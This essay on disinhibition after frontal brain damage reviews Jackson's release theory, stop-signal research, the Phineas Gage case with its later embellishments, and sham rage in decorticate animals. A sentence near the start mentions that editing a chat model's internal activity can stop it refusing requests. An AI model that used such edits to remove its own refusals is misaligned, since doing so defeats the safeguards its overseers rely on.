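# Disinhibition after frontal brain damage and dementia as evidence of drives held in check

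## What it means for brain damage to release a drive

Disinhibition, in neurology and psychiatry, is socially inappropriate, impulsive or rash behaviour that a person did not show before an injury or illness. It often follows damage to the front of the brain. For example, a courteous man may start to insult his neighbours, or a careful one may start to steal from shops. The most famous patient is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century American railway foreman whose conduct changed after an iron bar passed through his head. Disinhibition is also a core symptom of behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a progressive disease of the frontal and temporal lobes.

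The word "disinhibition" implies that brain damage has removed a restraint on something. On the release account, that something is a drive, a standing motive such as hunger, sex or aggression that makes an animal or person seek something without being told to. The urge was already there, and the damage lets it out. If this is right, the patients are evidence about everybody else, since healthy people would have the same urges and only healthy frontal tissue would keep them from acting on those urges. But a person may also behave badly after brain damage because he no longer understands the situation, no longer cares, or wants something more than he used to. It is safer to use "disinhibition" only for the behaviour and to argue about the cause separately. A similar argument has recently begun about language models, because editing a chat model's internal activity can make it stop refusing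 requests.

### Jackson, Ferrier and the idea of release

The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson (1835–1911) gave the release account its lasting form, notably in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884). He took from the philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that the nervous system evolved by adding newer, more complex layers over older ones. As Wiest recounts in *Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (2012), Jackson was interested in the reverse process, which he called dissolution. When a lesion (a damaged or destroyed area of the brain) removes a higher layer, it causes negative symptoms, which are the functions lost with the tissue, and positive symptoms, which are the activity of intact lower centres that the higher layer no longer restrains. For example, a stroke in the pathway that controls movement can weaken a leg, a negative symptom, and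 also exaggerate its reflexes, a positive symptom, because the brain no longer restrains the healthy spinal cord.

Another British neurologist, J. R. Reynolds, divided symptoms into positive and negative before Jackson did, according to *Primary and Secondary Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia*. Jackson linked the two types to a mechanism, and two details of that mechanism matter when the symptom is as complicated as human conduct.

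Jackson's term "positive" covers more than release. He counted a convulsion as a positive phenomenon, according to a profile in Hektoen International (2021), and *The start and development of epilepsy surgery in Europe* describes how he traced convulsions to abnormal discharges in the cortex. A convulsion therefore comes from overactive tissue, and a new behaviour after brain damage could in principle also come from overactivity somewhere, with every restraint still in place.

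The released functions are also cruder than the lost ones. *An introduction to the life and work of John Hughlings Jackson* describes them as less organised, less definite and more general. This description fits a hand that grasps whatever touches it, but it is a rather poor fit for a patient who plans a theft.

Jackson put the prefrontal cortex at the top of his hierarchy, and David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist who admired him, experimented on this region in monkeys. According to *A Summary of Ferrier's Localizations* (1879), electrically stimulating the region produced no movement, and destroying it caused no paralysis or loss of sensation, but the monkeys lost some of their capacity for attention and intelligent observation. Ferrier argued that the power to fix attention depends on inhibition. An old case report, *Report of Three Cases of Abscess of the Brain*, records his corollary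 that a person's will becomes impulsive instead of deliberate if the centres of inhibition are weak or the impulses of the moment are unusually strong.

Magrath Guimet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Behavioral Disinhibition in Frontotemporal Dementia?*, trace the classical clinical picture to the hypothesis that some brain structures generate impulses and the frontal lobe holds back those that would be inappropriate or harmful to act on. On this view, disinhibition can come from weakened control, which they call "loss of brakes", or from overly strong impulses, which they call "excess gas". Clouston, who ran the Royal Asylum in Edinburgh, had already made this distinction in *Modern Medico-Psychology and Psychiatry* (1895). He attributed morbid impulses either to a loss of inhibitory power or to an outpouring of energy too great for the controlling centres to regulate.

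Ferrier's evidence only weakly supports the theory that grew from it. He observed that his monkeys had become inattentive and explained this by a lack of inhibition. The 1879 summary does not describe any urge being released.

In *Disinhibition*, the neurologist Parvizi (2011) rejects the whole picture of a civilised cortex ruling over unruly deep structures as a Victorian inheritance. He objects that the wiring between them runs in both directions, which suggests that they influence each other. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, gives the historical claim some support. It describes how the Victorian middle class prized control over lust and disorder, and how writers of the period then applied that ideal to the brain. But a theory with suspect origins can still be true, so the objection depends on the anatomy. Two-way wiring rules out a simple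 chain of command, but the net effect of the frontal lobe could still be to hold back a given urge in a given situation.

### The anatomy, and what a lesion can show

A few brain regions come up repeatedly. The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead. Their rear part prepares and drives movement, and the large region in front of it is the prefrontal cortex. The underside of the prefrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, is the orbitofrontal cortex. It overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. The inferior frontal cortex is low on the outer side of the frontal lobe, roughly behind the temple. The pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare and cancel movements, is further back, near the midline at the top of the head. The anterior (front) temporal lobe is important for knowing what things, people and conventions mean.

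The hypothalamus and the amygdala lie deep in the brain. The hypothalamus takes part in hunger, sex and aggression, and the amygdala helps give events their emotional significance. The basal ganglia, which are also deep clusters of cells, help select some actions and hold back others. The release account usually places the urges in the deep structures and the restraint in the prefrontal cortex.

Suppose a man's orbitofrontal cortex is destroyed and he begins to grope strangers. If nothing else changed at the time, the lesion shows that his earlier conduct depended on that tissue or on fibres running through it, and that the rest of his brain is enough to produce groping. It does not show what the lost tissue did. The tissue may have held back a drive, or it may have supplied information he needed to restrain himself, as sight tells a driver when to brake. According to Hektoen International,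 Jackson kept the facts of localisation apart from concepts of function. That distinction is easy to forget when the symptom is vivid.

Distant effects, species differences and reorganisation further complicate the interpretation of brain lesions. Jackson's contemporary Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard held, as *Brown-Séquard* describes, that a lesion's symptoms arise in more or less distant parts of the brain, through an influence that spreads from the injured spot. He took this view very far, but a lesion can certainly disturb regions it does not touch. *A robust role for motor cortex* recounts a dispute about species differences at a congress in London in 1881. The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz argued from dogs with large cortical lesions that no single area was indispensable to any movement, and Ferrier answered that one should not generalise from the dog to other orders of animals.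 Brains also reorganise, so a patient who performs normally years after a stroke may have lost tissue that once mattered, with other tissue having taken over its function.

The release account needs separate evidence that the urge existed before the damage and of what kept the person from acting on it. Tests of what a patient knows, feels and can stop himself from doing after the damage can help show what had held him back. They are much weaker evidence that the urge was already there, since for that somebody has to know what he wanted, did or held back earlier. Neither answer settles the other. For example, a patient may have had the urge before the damage but not acted on it simply because he cared about the consequences, without any brake holding it in check.

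### Five explanations of the same act

Once these questions come apart, at least five explanations of a disinhibited act are available.

| Explanation | What the damage did | Was the urge there before? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost restraint | A process that stops actions failed | Yes | The person knows the rule and minds breaking it, acts all the same, and also fails to stop in unrelated tasks |
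| Lost concern | Breaking the rule lost its emotional weight | Yes | The person states the rule correctly, shows no guilt or alarm, and repeats the act after a reprimand |
| Lost social knowledge | The person stopped recognising what the situation or the rule requires | Yes, though it may have been an ordinary wish | The person misjudges situations in conversation as well as in life, and objections come as a surprise |
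| Stronger urge | The motive grew | Yes, but weaker | The person seeks the thing more even where nothing forbids it, and controls other urges normally |
| New behaviour | The damage produced conduct that answers to no earlier urge | No | Nobody can find an earlier trace of it, and the act serves no recognisable aim of the person's |

Magrath Guimet and colleagues give clinical vignettes that match three of the rows. One patient starts conversations with strangers and asks about private matters without understanding that this is inappropriate, which suggests lost social knowledge. Another enters the women's restroom at work because he is attracted to a colleague, agrees afterwards that it was wrong, and does it again. They read this as a loss of sensitivity to signs of punishment, which fits lost concern. A third takes an object from a shop, says he knew it was wrong and says he feels guilty,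 which looks like lost restraint. This sorting relies on what patients say about themselves, and a man can say he feels guilty because he has learned that people expect it. We also can't tell from the vignettes whether the attraction to the colleague or the desire for the object had grown since the illness began.

Lost social knowledge is easy to underrate because it looks like a failure of control. The review *Neurobehavioral Abnormalities Associated with Executive Dysfunction after Traumatic Brain Injury* treats many disinhibited acts as failures to appraise the context. Its examples are acts that would be ordinary in another setting: swearing that some workplaces would tolerate but a family would not, and innuendo that suits a partner but offends an acquaintance.

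A small sum shows how little the act itself reveals. This is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities in a patient. Suppose a person acts when

urge − (recognition × concern) − restraint

is above zero. Recognition is 1 if the person sees that the situation forbids the act and 0 if not. It multiplies concern because a rule that one does not notice cannot worry one.

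| Condition | Urge | Recognition | Concern | Restraint | Total | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 | No |
| Lost restraint | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Lost concern | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 | Yes |
| Lost social knowledge | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | +2 | Yes |
| Stronger urge | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | Yes |

Four different faults produce the same act, and only the last changes the urge. The table has no row for new behaviour because taking something out of the sum cannot produce it. If the urge was 0 before the damage, removing both concern and restraint leaves a total of 0, and nothing happens.

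Telling the patient plainly that the act is forbidden in that setting can distinguish some of the rows. If the fault was in recognition, and he can still take the explanation in, recognition goes back to 1 and the total returns to −1. If the fault was in concern, the reminder changes nothing, since 1 × 0 is still 0. Good behavior under close supervision does not identify the fault, because a companion who adds 2 points of outside restraint brings all four totals down to zero or below.

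In the same sum, if restraint is gone but concern is intact, an urge must exceed 3 to produce the act. If both are gone, any urge above 0 is enough. The wider the damage, the less the act implies a powerful drive, because a passing whim that the person would once have dismissed without effort becomes enough. Release does not require a strong drive, although accounts of it tend to suggest one.

Laboratory tests of stopping have the same ambiguity. Wiecki and Frank (2011) point out in *A computational model of inhibitory control in frontal cortex and basal ganglia* that a person may fail to withhold a response because of a faulty stopping process, motivation, attention, or a failure to keep the rule in mind. A poor score alone therefore does not show that the person has lost restraint.

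### Whether restraint is a separate process

The sum may be wrong to treat restraint as a separate quantity that pushes the urge down. Munakata and colleagues (2011), in *A unified framework for inhibitory control*, argue that the prefrontal cortex mainly keeps abstract information, such as a goal, active, and that inhibition follows from this in two ways. Prefrontal regions inhibit some deep brain structures directly and globally, by supplying information about when to shut down all processing there. Within the cortex, inhibition is indirect. The prefrontal cortex excites the options that serve the goal, and these outcompete the others.

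A dinner guest has two remarks in mind, a blunt one with a strength of 4 and a polite one with a strength of 3 (the numbers are again invented). The goal of not giving offence adds 2 to the polite remark, which wins by 5 to 4. If a lesion removes that support, the blunt remark wins by 4 to 3, although nothing had ever suppressed it and its own strength has not changed.

When brain damage weakens a person's goals and a competing response wins, the result looks the same to an onlooker as a broken brake. But the act shows only which response was strongest once the goal dropped out. That response need not express a drive, since it may be strong because it is a habit or because something in the room prompts it. The competition account also predicts failures that a broken brake does not. A person whose goals no longer get support should drop projects that nobody forbids, as well as doing things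 that everybody does. One of Clouston's patients fits this account surprisingly well. She made a short, explosive "ah" every few seconds, and he took her controlling centres to be weak. Yet she stopped when someone spoke to her, and she was silent while eating and walking. Talking and eating occupy the mouth, but walking doesn't, so any other activity may have been enough to stop the noise.

The competition account still leaves room for release. Munakata and colleagues retain direct inhibition of some structures beneath the cortex, where the drives lie according to the release account.

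The case for a dedicated stopping system comes from a narrower kind of experiment, the stop-signal task, in which a person presses a button as fast as possible when an arrow appears. On a minority of trials, a stop signal follows a fraction of a second later, and the person has to try not to press. Psychologists model this as a race between a go process started by the arrow and a stop process started by the stop signal, with the outcome depending on which finishes first. By varying the delay before the stop signal, researchers can estimate how long stopping takes, even though a successful stop produces no button press to time.

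Aron, Robbins and Poldrack (2014), in *Inhibition and the right inferior frontal cortex*, hold that the right inferior frontal cortex implements a brake on responses. Outside signals or the person's own goals can turn it on, fully or in part, and it acts through the basal ganglia. Their evidence includes findings that damage to this region slowed patients' stopping, while damage to the left side did not. In a reply to critics, *Right inferior frontal cortex* (2014), they cite another group's study in which patients had to respond to every digit except 3. Of six patients whose right frontal lesions overlapped the region, four pressed wrongly on 60 per cent or more of the 3s. The researchers retested two of them years later and found the same failure, but it disappeared when they reversed the task so that the rare digit was the one to respond to. This is good evidence that the patients' problem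 was withholding a response rather than noticing a rare event, though it comes from only two people.

The rival reading is that the region detects important signals and something else does the stopping. Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (*The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, 2010) kept the signals of the stop task constant but changed what people had to do when they saw them. The region responded to important signals whether or not a stop followed. Chatham, Claus and colleagues (*Cognitive Control Reflects Context Monitoring, Not Motoric Stopping, in Response Inhibition*, 2012) used a signal to make the response twice, and found that stopping needed no control beyond that involved in monitoring for signals. The lesion evidence is also open to question, because damage on the left side can impair withholding too. Swick, Ashley and Turken (*Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical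 for response inhibition*, 2008) tested twelve people with such damage, who did disproportionately badly when the signal to withhold was rare and withholding was therefore hardest.

Aron and his co-authors reply that the "respond twice" signal slowed the first response, as a brake would, and that where it did not, the brake may have come on too late. They add that the patients with left-sided damage may have failed to keep a verbal rule ("not the letter X") in mind, rather than lost the ability to stop. Swick and Chatham (2014), in *Ten years of inhibition revisited*, object that the hypothesis of a brake that can operate without any visible effect is close to unfalsifiable.

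The complaint is reasonable because button presses alone can't show whether a brake is hidden or absent. But Aron and colleagues do say that it would count against their view if disrupting the region impaired attention or monitoring while leaving stopping intact.

Newer work has brought the two views closer together. Schaum, Pinzuti and colleagues (2021), in *Right inferior frontal gyrus implements motor inhibitory control via beta-band oscillations*, support the view that this region itself inhibits movement. Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022), in *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation*, found that patients with damage there had trouble starting the stop process but no trouble carrying it out, which suggests that the region's role is more to trigger the process.

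*Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping*, published by Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues in September 2026, directly compared stopping an action with ignoring an irrelevant signal. People pressed two buttons at once. If one arrow turned orange, they had to cancel that hand's press, and if it turned purple, they had to ignore the change. In the 28 people with usable brain recordings, the pre-supplementary motor area was more active on successful stops than on ignored signals, while the inferior frontal cortex showed no such difference. This agrees with a two-stage model in which the inferior frontal cortex briefly pauses all movement after any surprise and the pre-supplementary motor area then cancels the particular action. The result does not clearly refute the idea that the inferior frontal cortex acts as a brake, because Aron and colleagues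 had already proposed that salient signals trigger braking automatically, and the optical method Kemp and colleagues used reaches only about 1.5 centimetres into the cortex.

There is decent evidence for a fast, general pause, and weaker evidence that one patch of cortex is devoted to it. It is unclear how far either finding applies to rudeness or sexual assault. Aron (2011), in *From Reactive to Proactive and Selective Control*, observed that most impulses are motivational or emotional, whereas research had made the most progress on movements. *Common neural and transcriptional correlates of inhibitory control underlie emotion regulation*, a meta-analysis of 95 imaging studies, finds a shared network for regulating emotion and controlling memory that resembles the one for stopping movements. But the shared activity could equally reflect attention, which all these tasks require.

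The brake's location is also a problem, because Aron and colleagues place it in the right inferior frontal cortex and explicitly exclude the orbitofrontal cortex, the area doctors most often link to disinhibited conduct. If they are right, a patient who loses his manners after a purely orbitofrontal lesion still has his brake, and another explanation in the table must account for his behavior.

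## Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848, Phineas Gage, then 25, was blasting rock for a railway near Cavendish, Vermont. He was packing gunpowder into a drilled hole with a tamping iron, a smooth, pointed rod about 110 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, weighing about 6 kilograms. The powder exploded and shot the rod through his head. It entered under his left cheekbone, passed behind the eye and came out through the top of his skull near the midline. Gage was speaking within minutes. He rode to his lodgings sitting up in an ox cart and told John Harlow, the local doctor who took over his treatment, that he hoped he was not much hurt.

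An infection then nearly killed Gage. Two weeks after the accident, when he was barely conscious and his coffin was ready, Harlow opened an abscess under the skin of Gage's forehead and drained about a quarter of a litre of pus. About eight weeks later Gage was well enough to go home to New Hampshire.

### What Harlow saw and what he made of it

Harlow reported the case in a letter to a Boston medical journal that December and promised to describe Gage's mental state another time. Barker (1995), in *Phineas among the phrenologists*, singles out the letter's observation that Gage's memory was perfect but that he would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed.

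Harlow took twenty years to publish the promised description, in *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1868). It reports that Gage returned to Cavendish in April 1849 in good physical health and asked for his old job. His employers had thought him their most capable foreman, but they refused because his mind had changed so much. He sometimes swore grossly, which he had not done before, and showed little deference to other people. He was impatient with restraint or advice when it conflicted with his desires. He could be very obstinate, yet he kept making plans and dropping them for others. His friends said he was "no longer Gage".

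All of this is observation, though some reached Harlow second-hand. His interpretation was that the accident seemed to have destroyed the balance between Gage's "intellectual faculties and animal propensities". He described Gage as a child in intellect with "the animal passions of a strong man". This is a release account, in which the passions are those any strong man would have and the intellect that used to balance them has shrunk.

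Harlow never reports what Gage's "animal passions" made him do. Kean (2014) points out in *Phineas Gage, Neuroscience's Most Famous Patient* that the phrase could refer to appetite, sex or almost anything else. The one episode in which Harlow says Gage's friends could not control him dates from November 1848. Gage insisted on going out every day, made arrangements to go home, and caught a chill because he went without an overcoat. He had spent two months in a sickroom, so his wish to go home is little evidence of animal passions.

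Harlow's notes for 15 October 1848, a month after the accident, already describe Gage as capricious, childish, obstinate and unwilling to yield to restraint that conflicted with his desires. His wound was still discharging pus at the time. The description of April 1849 repeats these points in nearly the same words, so either the traits lasted or Harlow's first impression of a very sick man influenced his later one. The obstinacy may not have been new. Harlow credits Gage with an "iron will" before the accident, and the October note calls his will "as indomitable as ever".

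### Phrenology and the first release account

Harlow's talk of faculties and propensities came from phrenology, which the physician Franz Joseph Gall founded in Vienna in the late 1790s. Phrenology divided the brain into 27 "organs", each supposedly controlling one trait, such as courage, religious veneration or love of children. A stronger trait was thought to have a larger organ, which raised a bump on the skull that a trained examiner could feel with his fingers to read character. Harlow learned physiology from a professor whose textbook devoted most of its pages on the intellectual and moral faculties to phrenology, and Barker finds signs that Harlow helped to organise phrenological lectures in the early 1840s. Malcolm Macmillan, the psychologist and historian who has done most to check the Gage story, concludes in the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story* that phrenological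 ideas clearly influenced Harlow's account.

Phrenologists published a release account of Gage long before Harlow did. In 1851 the *American Phrenological Journal* reported that Gage had become too coarse and profane for decent company. According to the journal, the rod had passed through the organs of benevolence and veneration, which left the animal propensities in "absolute control" of his character. Barker thinks that Nelson Sizer, a travelling lecturer, probably got the facts from Harlow and supplied the theory himself. The theory has the same outline as the one Jackson introduced to neurology in 1884. But the phrenologists based their version on a map of the skull, and nobody had observed Gage restraining any impulses.

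Most doctors accepted the account of Henry Bigelow, professor of surgery at Harvard, who observed Gage in Boston for eight or nine weeks from November 1849 and pronounced him recovered in body and mind. Bigelow had studied in Paris under a physiologist who taught that people could lose large amounts of brain with their intelligence intact. He quoted long stretches of Harlow's letter but left out Harlow's promise to describe Gage's mental state. Barker found fourteen comments on the case in American medical journals before 1868. Eleven relied on Bigelow's version, and none of these mentioned any mental deficit. Opponents of phrenology cited Gage as proof that the brain organs it proposed did not exist.

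For twenty years, Gage served as evidence both that brain damage could release the passions and that the front of the brain did very little. Harlow and Bigelow each saw roughly what their training had prepared them to see. Harlow's account still deserves more weight because it reports that employers who had valued Gage refused to have him back, a fact Harlow could not have drawn from any theory of the skull. Bigelow may have missed the problem because, as Kean suggests, he probably tested only movement and the senses, as doctors of the time commonly did.

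Harlow's paper appeared in an obscure journal but changed American opinion within a few years. Ferrier still wrote in 1876 that Gage had no obvious loss of intellectual power. He then obtained the paper from a colleague at Harvard and used the case in his 1878 lectures on the localisation of brain disease. In a letter about the case, he complained of the "inexactitude and distortion" that people with a pet theory introduced into reports of brain injuries.

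### What later writers added

Modern accounts distort the case much more. Macmillan (2008), in *Phineas Gage*, combines them into a composite portrait of a violent, quarrelsome, boastful drunk with impaired sexuality, who will not work, drifts around fairgrounds as a freak and dies penniless. Harlow does not mention sexual behaviour or drinking, and he describes no violence. The claim that Gage was a liar seems to come from his mother's remark that he entertained his small nephews and nieces with invented adventures.

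Some additions to Gage's story came from what writers had read about psychiatric patients who had frontal lobe surgery. These operations began in the 1930s and included lobotomy, which cuts the lobes' connections to the rest of the brain. According to the University of Akron account, these patients are the source of the claims that Gage was slovenly and that he had less sexual drive but talked about sex more freely. Other authors claimed he was promiscuous. *Descartes' Error*, a popular 1994 book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, describes him drinking and brawling.

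Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, checked how often such claims appear in scientific journals. Of the 25 articles from 1994 to 2020 that he could assess, 13 gave Gage psychopath-like traits such as frequent lying, insulting people or violence. Only four mentioned that he later found work and led a fairly stable life. Milder claims still appear. For example, *Shadows of the mind*, a history of brain injury, describes Gage as negligent and unable to take responsibility, though Harlow reported neither trait.

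The release account depends on sexual and aggressive drives, but later writers made up the sexual and aggressive behavior attributed to Gage. The recorded traits are bad language, bad manners, stubbornness and poor follow-through. Someone who learns the case from a textbook and finds the release account convincing may be responding to invented evidence.

### Gage's later life

Gage exhibited himself for a time, including at Barnum's American Museum in New York. From early 1851 he worked for about a year and a half at a livery stable and coach business in Hanover, New Hampshire. He then went to Chile with a man who was starting a coach line and, by the usual account, spent nearly seven years there looking after horses and driving six-horse coaches. These dates are uncertain. Harlow wrote that Gage left New England in August 1852, but Gage apparently wrote a note dated August 1854 asking for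 the return of his iron, which he had left with the Harvard medical museum. If he sailed only after that, he spent about five years in Chile.

An 1860 advertisement for the coach from Valparaíso to Santiago lists a 4 a.m. start and a 13-hour, 110-mile journey. In the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*, Macmillan infers from it that a driver had to see to the horses, load luggage, collect fares and keep passengers comfortable, all in a country whose language and customs were new to Gage. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859, said that he knew Gage well and that Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". Gage became restless again only after epileptic seizures began in February 1860, when he moved from one farm job to another. He died that May.

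Macmillan and his colleague Matthew Lena argue that Gage made a social recovery. They hypothesise that the fixed routine of coach work let him relearn the skills and self-control he had lost, much as structured programmes help patients today. They compare him with a woman whose frontal lobes were both severely damaged on the underside when she was 17. She behaved without inhibition for ten years, until she began living with a man who wrote out a list of personal and household tasks to do in the same order every day. Nineteen years after her injury she could look after herself, do the housework and shop, although she was still childish and rather irritable.

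*More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident* calls the hypothesis "frankly speculative". Nobody described how well Gage did his work in Chile, and Trevitt had not known him before the accident. Still, a man who could not control himself would be unlikely to stay steadily employed for years.

If Gage did recover, the dead tissue cannot have been the only thing able to keep him civil, because it did not grow back. Other tissue may have taken over. Harlow believed that the intact right side of the brain did the work alone, though feebly. Or the job may have helped Gage as the list helped the young woman, since a timetable and waiting passengers remind a person of a goal he can't keep in mind unaided. Such reminders would help whether he had lost a brake on his impulses or only the support that lets a goal win out over competing impulses.

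Gage's early behaviour may also have come partly from temporary causes. Schleim lists infection, fever, coma, psychological trauma and how people may have reacted to Gage's damaged face. He adds that the employers' refusal could have provoked some of the swearing. To the extent that this is right, Gage's conduct in 1849 is poor evidence of what the lost tissue did.

### Where the rod went

Harlow's idea that the right side of Gage's brain took over can be correct only if that side survived the injury. No one examined the brain after Gage died, so every estimate of the damage starts from his skull, which his family gave Harlow some years later.

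Harlow concluded from Gage's skull that the rod had destroyed only tissue on the left. In 1982 Rick and Ken Tyler examined CT scans of the skull and judged that the right side had been damaged too. Hanna Damasio and colleagues (1994) measured Gage's skull, digitally stretched another person's skull to match, and placed the best-fitting brain from their collection inside it. In their model the rod came out further to the right and damaged both frontal lobes. Peter Ratiu and colleagues (2004) instead built their model from fine scans of Gage's own skull. They noticed that the entry hole was narrower than the rod, so the bone must have swung open like a hinge and closed again. Their model put the exit left of the midline and the damage in the left frontal lobe alone.

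Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, used the same scans to work out which paths the rod could have taken without breaking bones that are intact. They fitted brain scans of 110 right-handed men aged 25 to 36 to Gage's skull and ran the most likely path through them. The path never crossed the midline. On average it hit about 4 per cent of the cortex's grey matter, where the nerve cells lie, and 11 per cent of the white matter, the fibres that connect them. The worst damage was to the left orbitofrontal cortex, where one groove lost about 91 per cent of its volume.

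The team also simulated 500 injuries of similar size elsewhere in the brain. Jarrett (2012) reports in *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage* that the rod did less damage to the brain's network than the average simulated injury. If the accident changed Gage's character more than another wound of that size would have, it must be because of which connections he lost.

The models that place the damage on the left side are more careful, mainly because they use Gage's real skull. But all these models trace only the rod's path. Macmillan notes that bone fragments, bleeding and infection would have destroyed more tissue, and that nobody can know exactly how Gage's brain sat in his skull.

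In every reconstruction, the rod misses the right inferior frontal cortex, where Aron and colleagues locate the brake on responses. Even Damasio and colleagues, who place some damage on the right, put it nearer the midline. If that brake exists and the infection spared it, Gage still had it, although he may have lost some of the fibres that carried signals to it. The rod did little more damage to the left inferior frontal cortex, which Swick and colleagues link to withholding a response. Van Horn and colleagues estimate that it destroyed a little over a quarter of the region's front portion and almost nothing further back.

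The severed connections could also explain Gage's behavior in more than one way. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* identifies three damaged networks. One links the orbitofrontal cortex to the anterior temporal lobe and amygdala, and losing it could have affected Gage's social knowledge or his concern. Another runs from the frontal lobe through the basal ganglia and back, and damage to it could have affected his ability to stop. The third connects frontal regions with one another.

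### Which explanations fit

Swearing is the best candidate for a released urge. Harlow wrote that Gage had not sworn before, which establishes a change in conduct but not whether he had previously felt like swearing and held back. Gage had also lost an eye and his job, which gave him more reason to swear, so the urge itself may have become stronger. It is equally hard to rule out that the swearing was new behaviour with no earlier urge behind it, because no one recorded what Gage was tempted to do before the accident.

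Harlow's remark about advice is more useful. People evidently told Gage when he was doing something unwise or unwelcome, and he resisted if their advice conflicted with what he wanted. If he had merely failed to recognise what a situation required, telling him should often have been enough. Lost social knowledge alone is therefore a poor explanation of his behaviour. Lost restraint and lost concern both remain possible, because Harlow does not say whether Gage regretted anything afterwards.

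Gage's abandoned plans fit the release account least well. Nobody had forbidden the plans, and dropping them satisfied no obvious appetite. The competition account of Munakata and colleagues, in which weakened goals cause disinhibition, explains the abandoned plans better and could explain the rudeness too. His obstinacy fits this account less neatly, unless it was the iron will he had before the injury. To go further, we would need a full description of at least one rude act, including what Gage wanted, what somebody told him and what he said about it later, but Harlow left none.

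## Rage, reflexes and habits released in animals and patients

Nobody knows what Gage held back before his accident, so his case can't show that the damage released it. Animal experiments suit the question better because the researcher knows how the animal behaved beforehand, chooses which tissue to remove, and can cut again to find out what the new behaviour depends on. The strongest evidence for release comes from cats and dogs that flew into a rage after researchers removed the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer.

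### Rage without a cortex

Goltz, the physiologist who disagreed with Ferrier in London in 1881, supplied some of the earliest evidence. According to *Cost-benefit analysis*, a review of research on fighting, dogs and cats without their upper brain were abnormally aggressive, sometimes spontaneously and sometimes when merely handled. Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, writes that the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bechterev reported in 1887 that various animals still showed other emotional reactions after he removed their cerebral hemispheres. Painful stimuli made the cats snarl and the dogs whine, bark and show their teeth, while stroking made the cats purr and the dogs wag their tails.

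Cannon, an American physiologist, had produced the best-known version of the rage himself. In 1925 he and Sydney Britton anesthetized cats with ether and removed their cortex. When the cats woke, they showed every sign of intense fury without being provoked. Cannon's collaborator Philip Bard then removed more and more of the brain to find out which parts this "sham rage" depended on. The rage continued after he removed everything in front of the diencephalon, the deep region containing the thalamus and hypothalamus. It subsided only when he removed the lower rear part of that region, which lecture notes from Columbia University identify as the posterior hypothalamus.

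In 1904 Woodworth and Sherrington cut through the brain stem of cats below the thalamus. The cats still showed many bodily signs of great excitement, but only when the researchers strongly stimulated a sensory nerve. The lower brain stem can apparently produce much of the rage reaction under strong stimulation, while a brain that keeps its posterior hypothalamus produces a coordinated rage at a touch. Stimulation experiments also implicate the posterior hypothalamus. *Cost-benefit analysis* cites several in which electrical current there made birds and cats behave aggressively.

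Ordinary cats have this reaction too. Cannon describes how a cat facing a barking dog hisses, growls, pulls back its ears, shows its teeth and lifts a paw to strike. Surgery destroys connections, so it could hardly have built such an organised reaction by the time the ether wore off. The circuit must already have existed below the cortex. An intact cat does not attack when handled gently, so the removed tissue must have helped to keep the reaction in check. This is close to a pure case of the release that Jackson described.

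### Whether sham rage is a drive

According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, Cannon came to regard the hypothalamus as a continuous reservoir of emotional and instinctive energy, whose impulses the cortex controlled. On this view, the cat's aggression had been present all along, but the cortex had kept it under control.

Sham rage doesn't fit the idea of a stored-up drive to fight very well. According to the Columbia notes, harmless stimuli set it off, and it died down quickly once the stimulus was gone. It had no direction, and the animals even bit themselves. An animal with a standing drive to fight should look for an opponent and stay hostile for a while after the provocation ends. The spontaneous outbursts that Cannon and Britton saw count somewhat in favour of a drive, because nothing obvious set them off, but they were aimed at nobody and so were not much like seeking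 a fight.

However, the attacks may have been badly aimed because the cats had also lost the cortex they needed to recognise and locate an opponent. A cat that wanted to attack but could not make out its target might bite whatever was nearest, including itself. The operation removed both the supposed restraint and the means of directing an attack, so the experiment can't show which loss made the rage so aimless.

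*Affect before diagnosis* (2026) argues that these animals keep real motives, because animals without a cortex orient to things, pursue goals and choose between courses of action. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had sixteen graduate students watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had undergone a sham operation. Twelve of the students mistook the intact rat for the one without a cortex, usually because the damaged animal seemed more engaged and exploratory.

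The students' mistake is good evidence that motivated behaviour can survive without a cortex, but weaker evidence about adult cats, because a brain damaged at three days old has a long time to reorganise. It also doesn't suggest that the cortex restrains every urge. Rats without a cortex play about as vigorously as other rats, whereas cats without one become far more easily enraged. If the cortex restrained all drives equally, removing it should also have made the rats play much more.

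People can say what they feel during such outbursts, and their reports are mixed. Cannon compared the cats with patients who have pseudobulbar palsy, a condition in which damage on both sides of the brain weakens voluntary control of the face. Many of these patients can't purse their lips or frown on request, yet the same muscles work normally in fits of laughing or crying that they can't stop. Tilney and Morrison collected 173 cases and found such fits in nearly half. One patient laughed with few pauses from ten in the morning until two in the afternoon. Patients may laugh hard and feel no amusement. In such cases the damage has released the movements of an emotion without the emotion, so the laughter doesn't suggest that they had been suppressing a wish to laugh.

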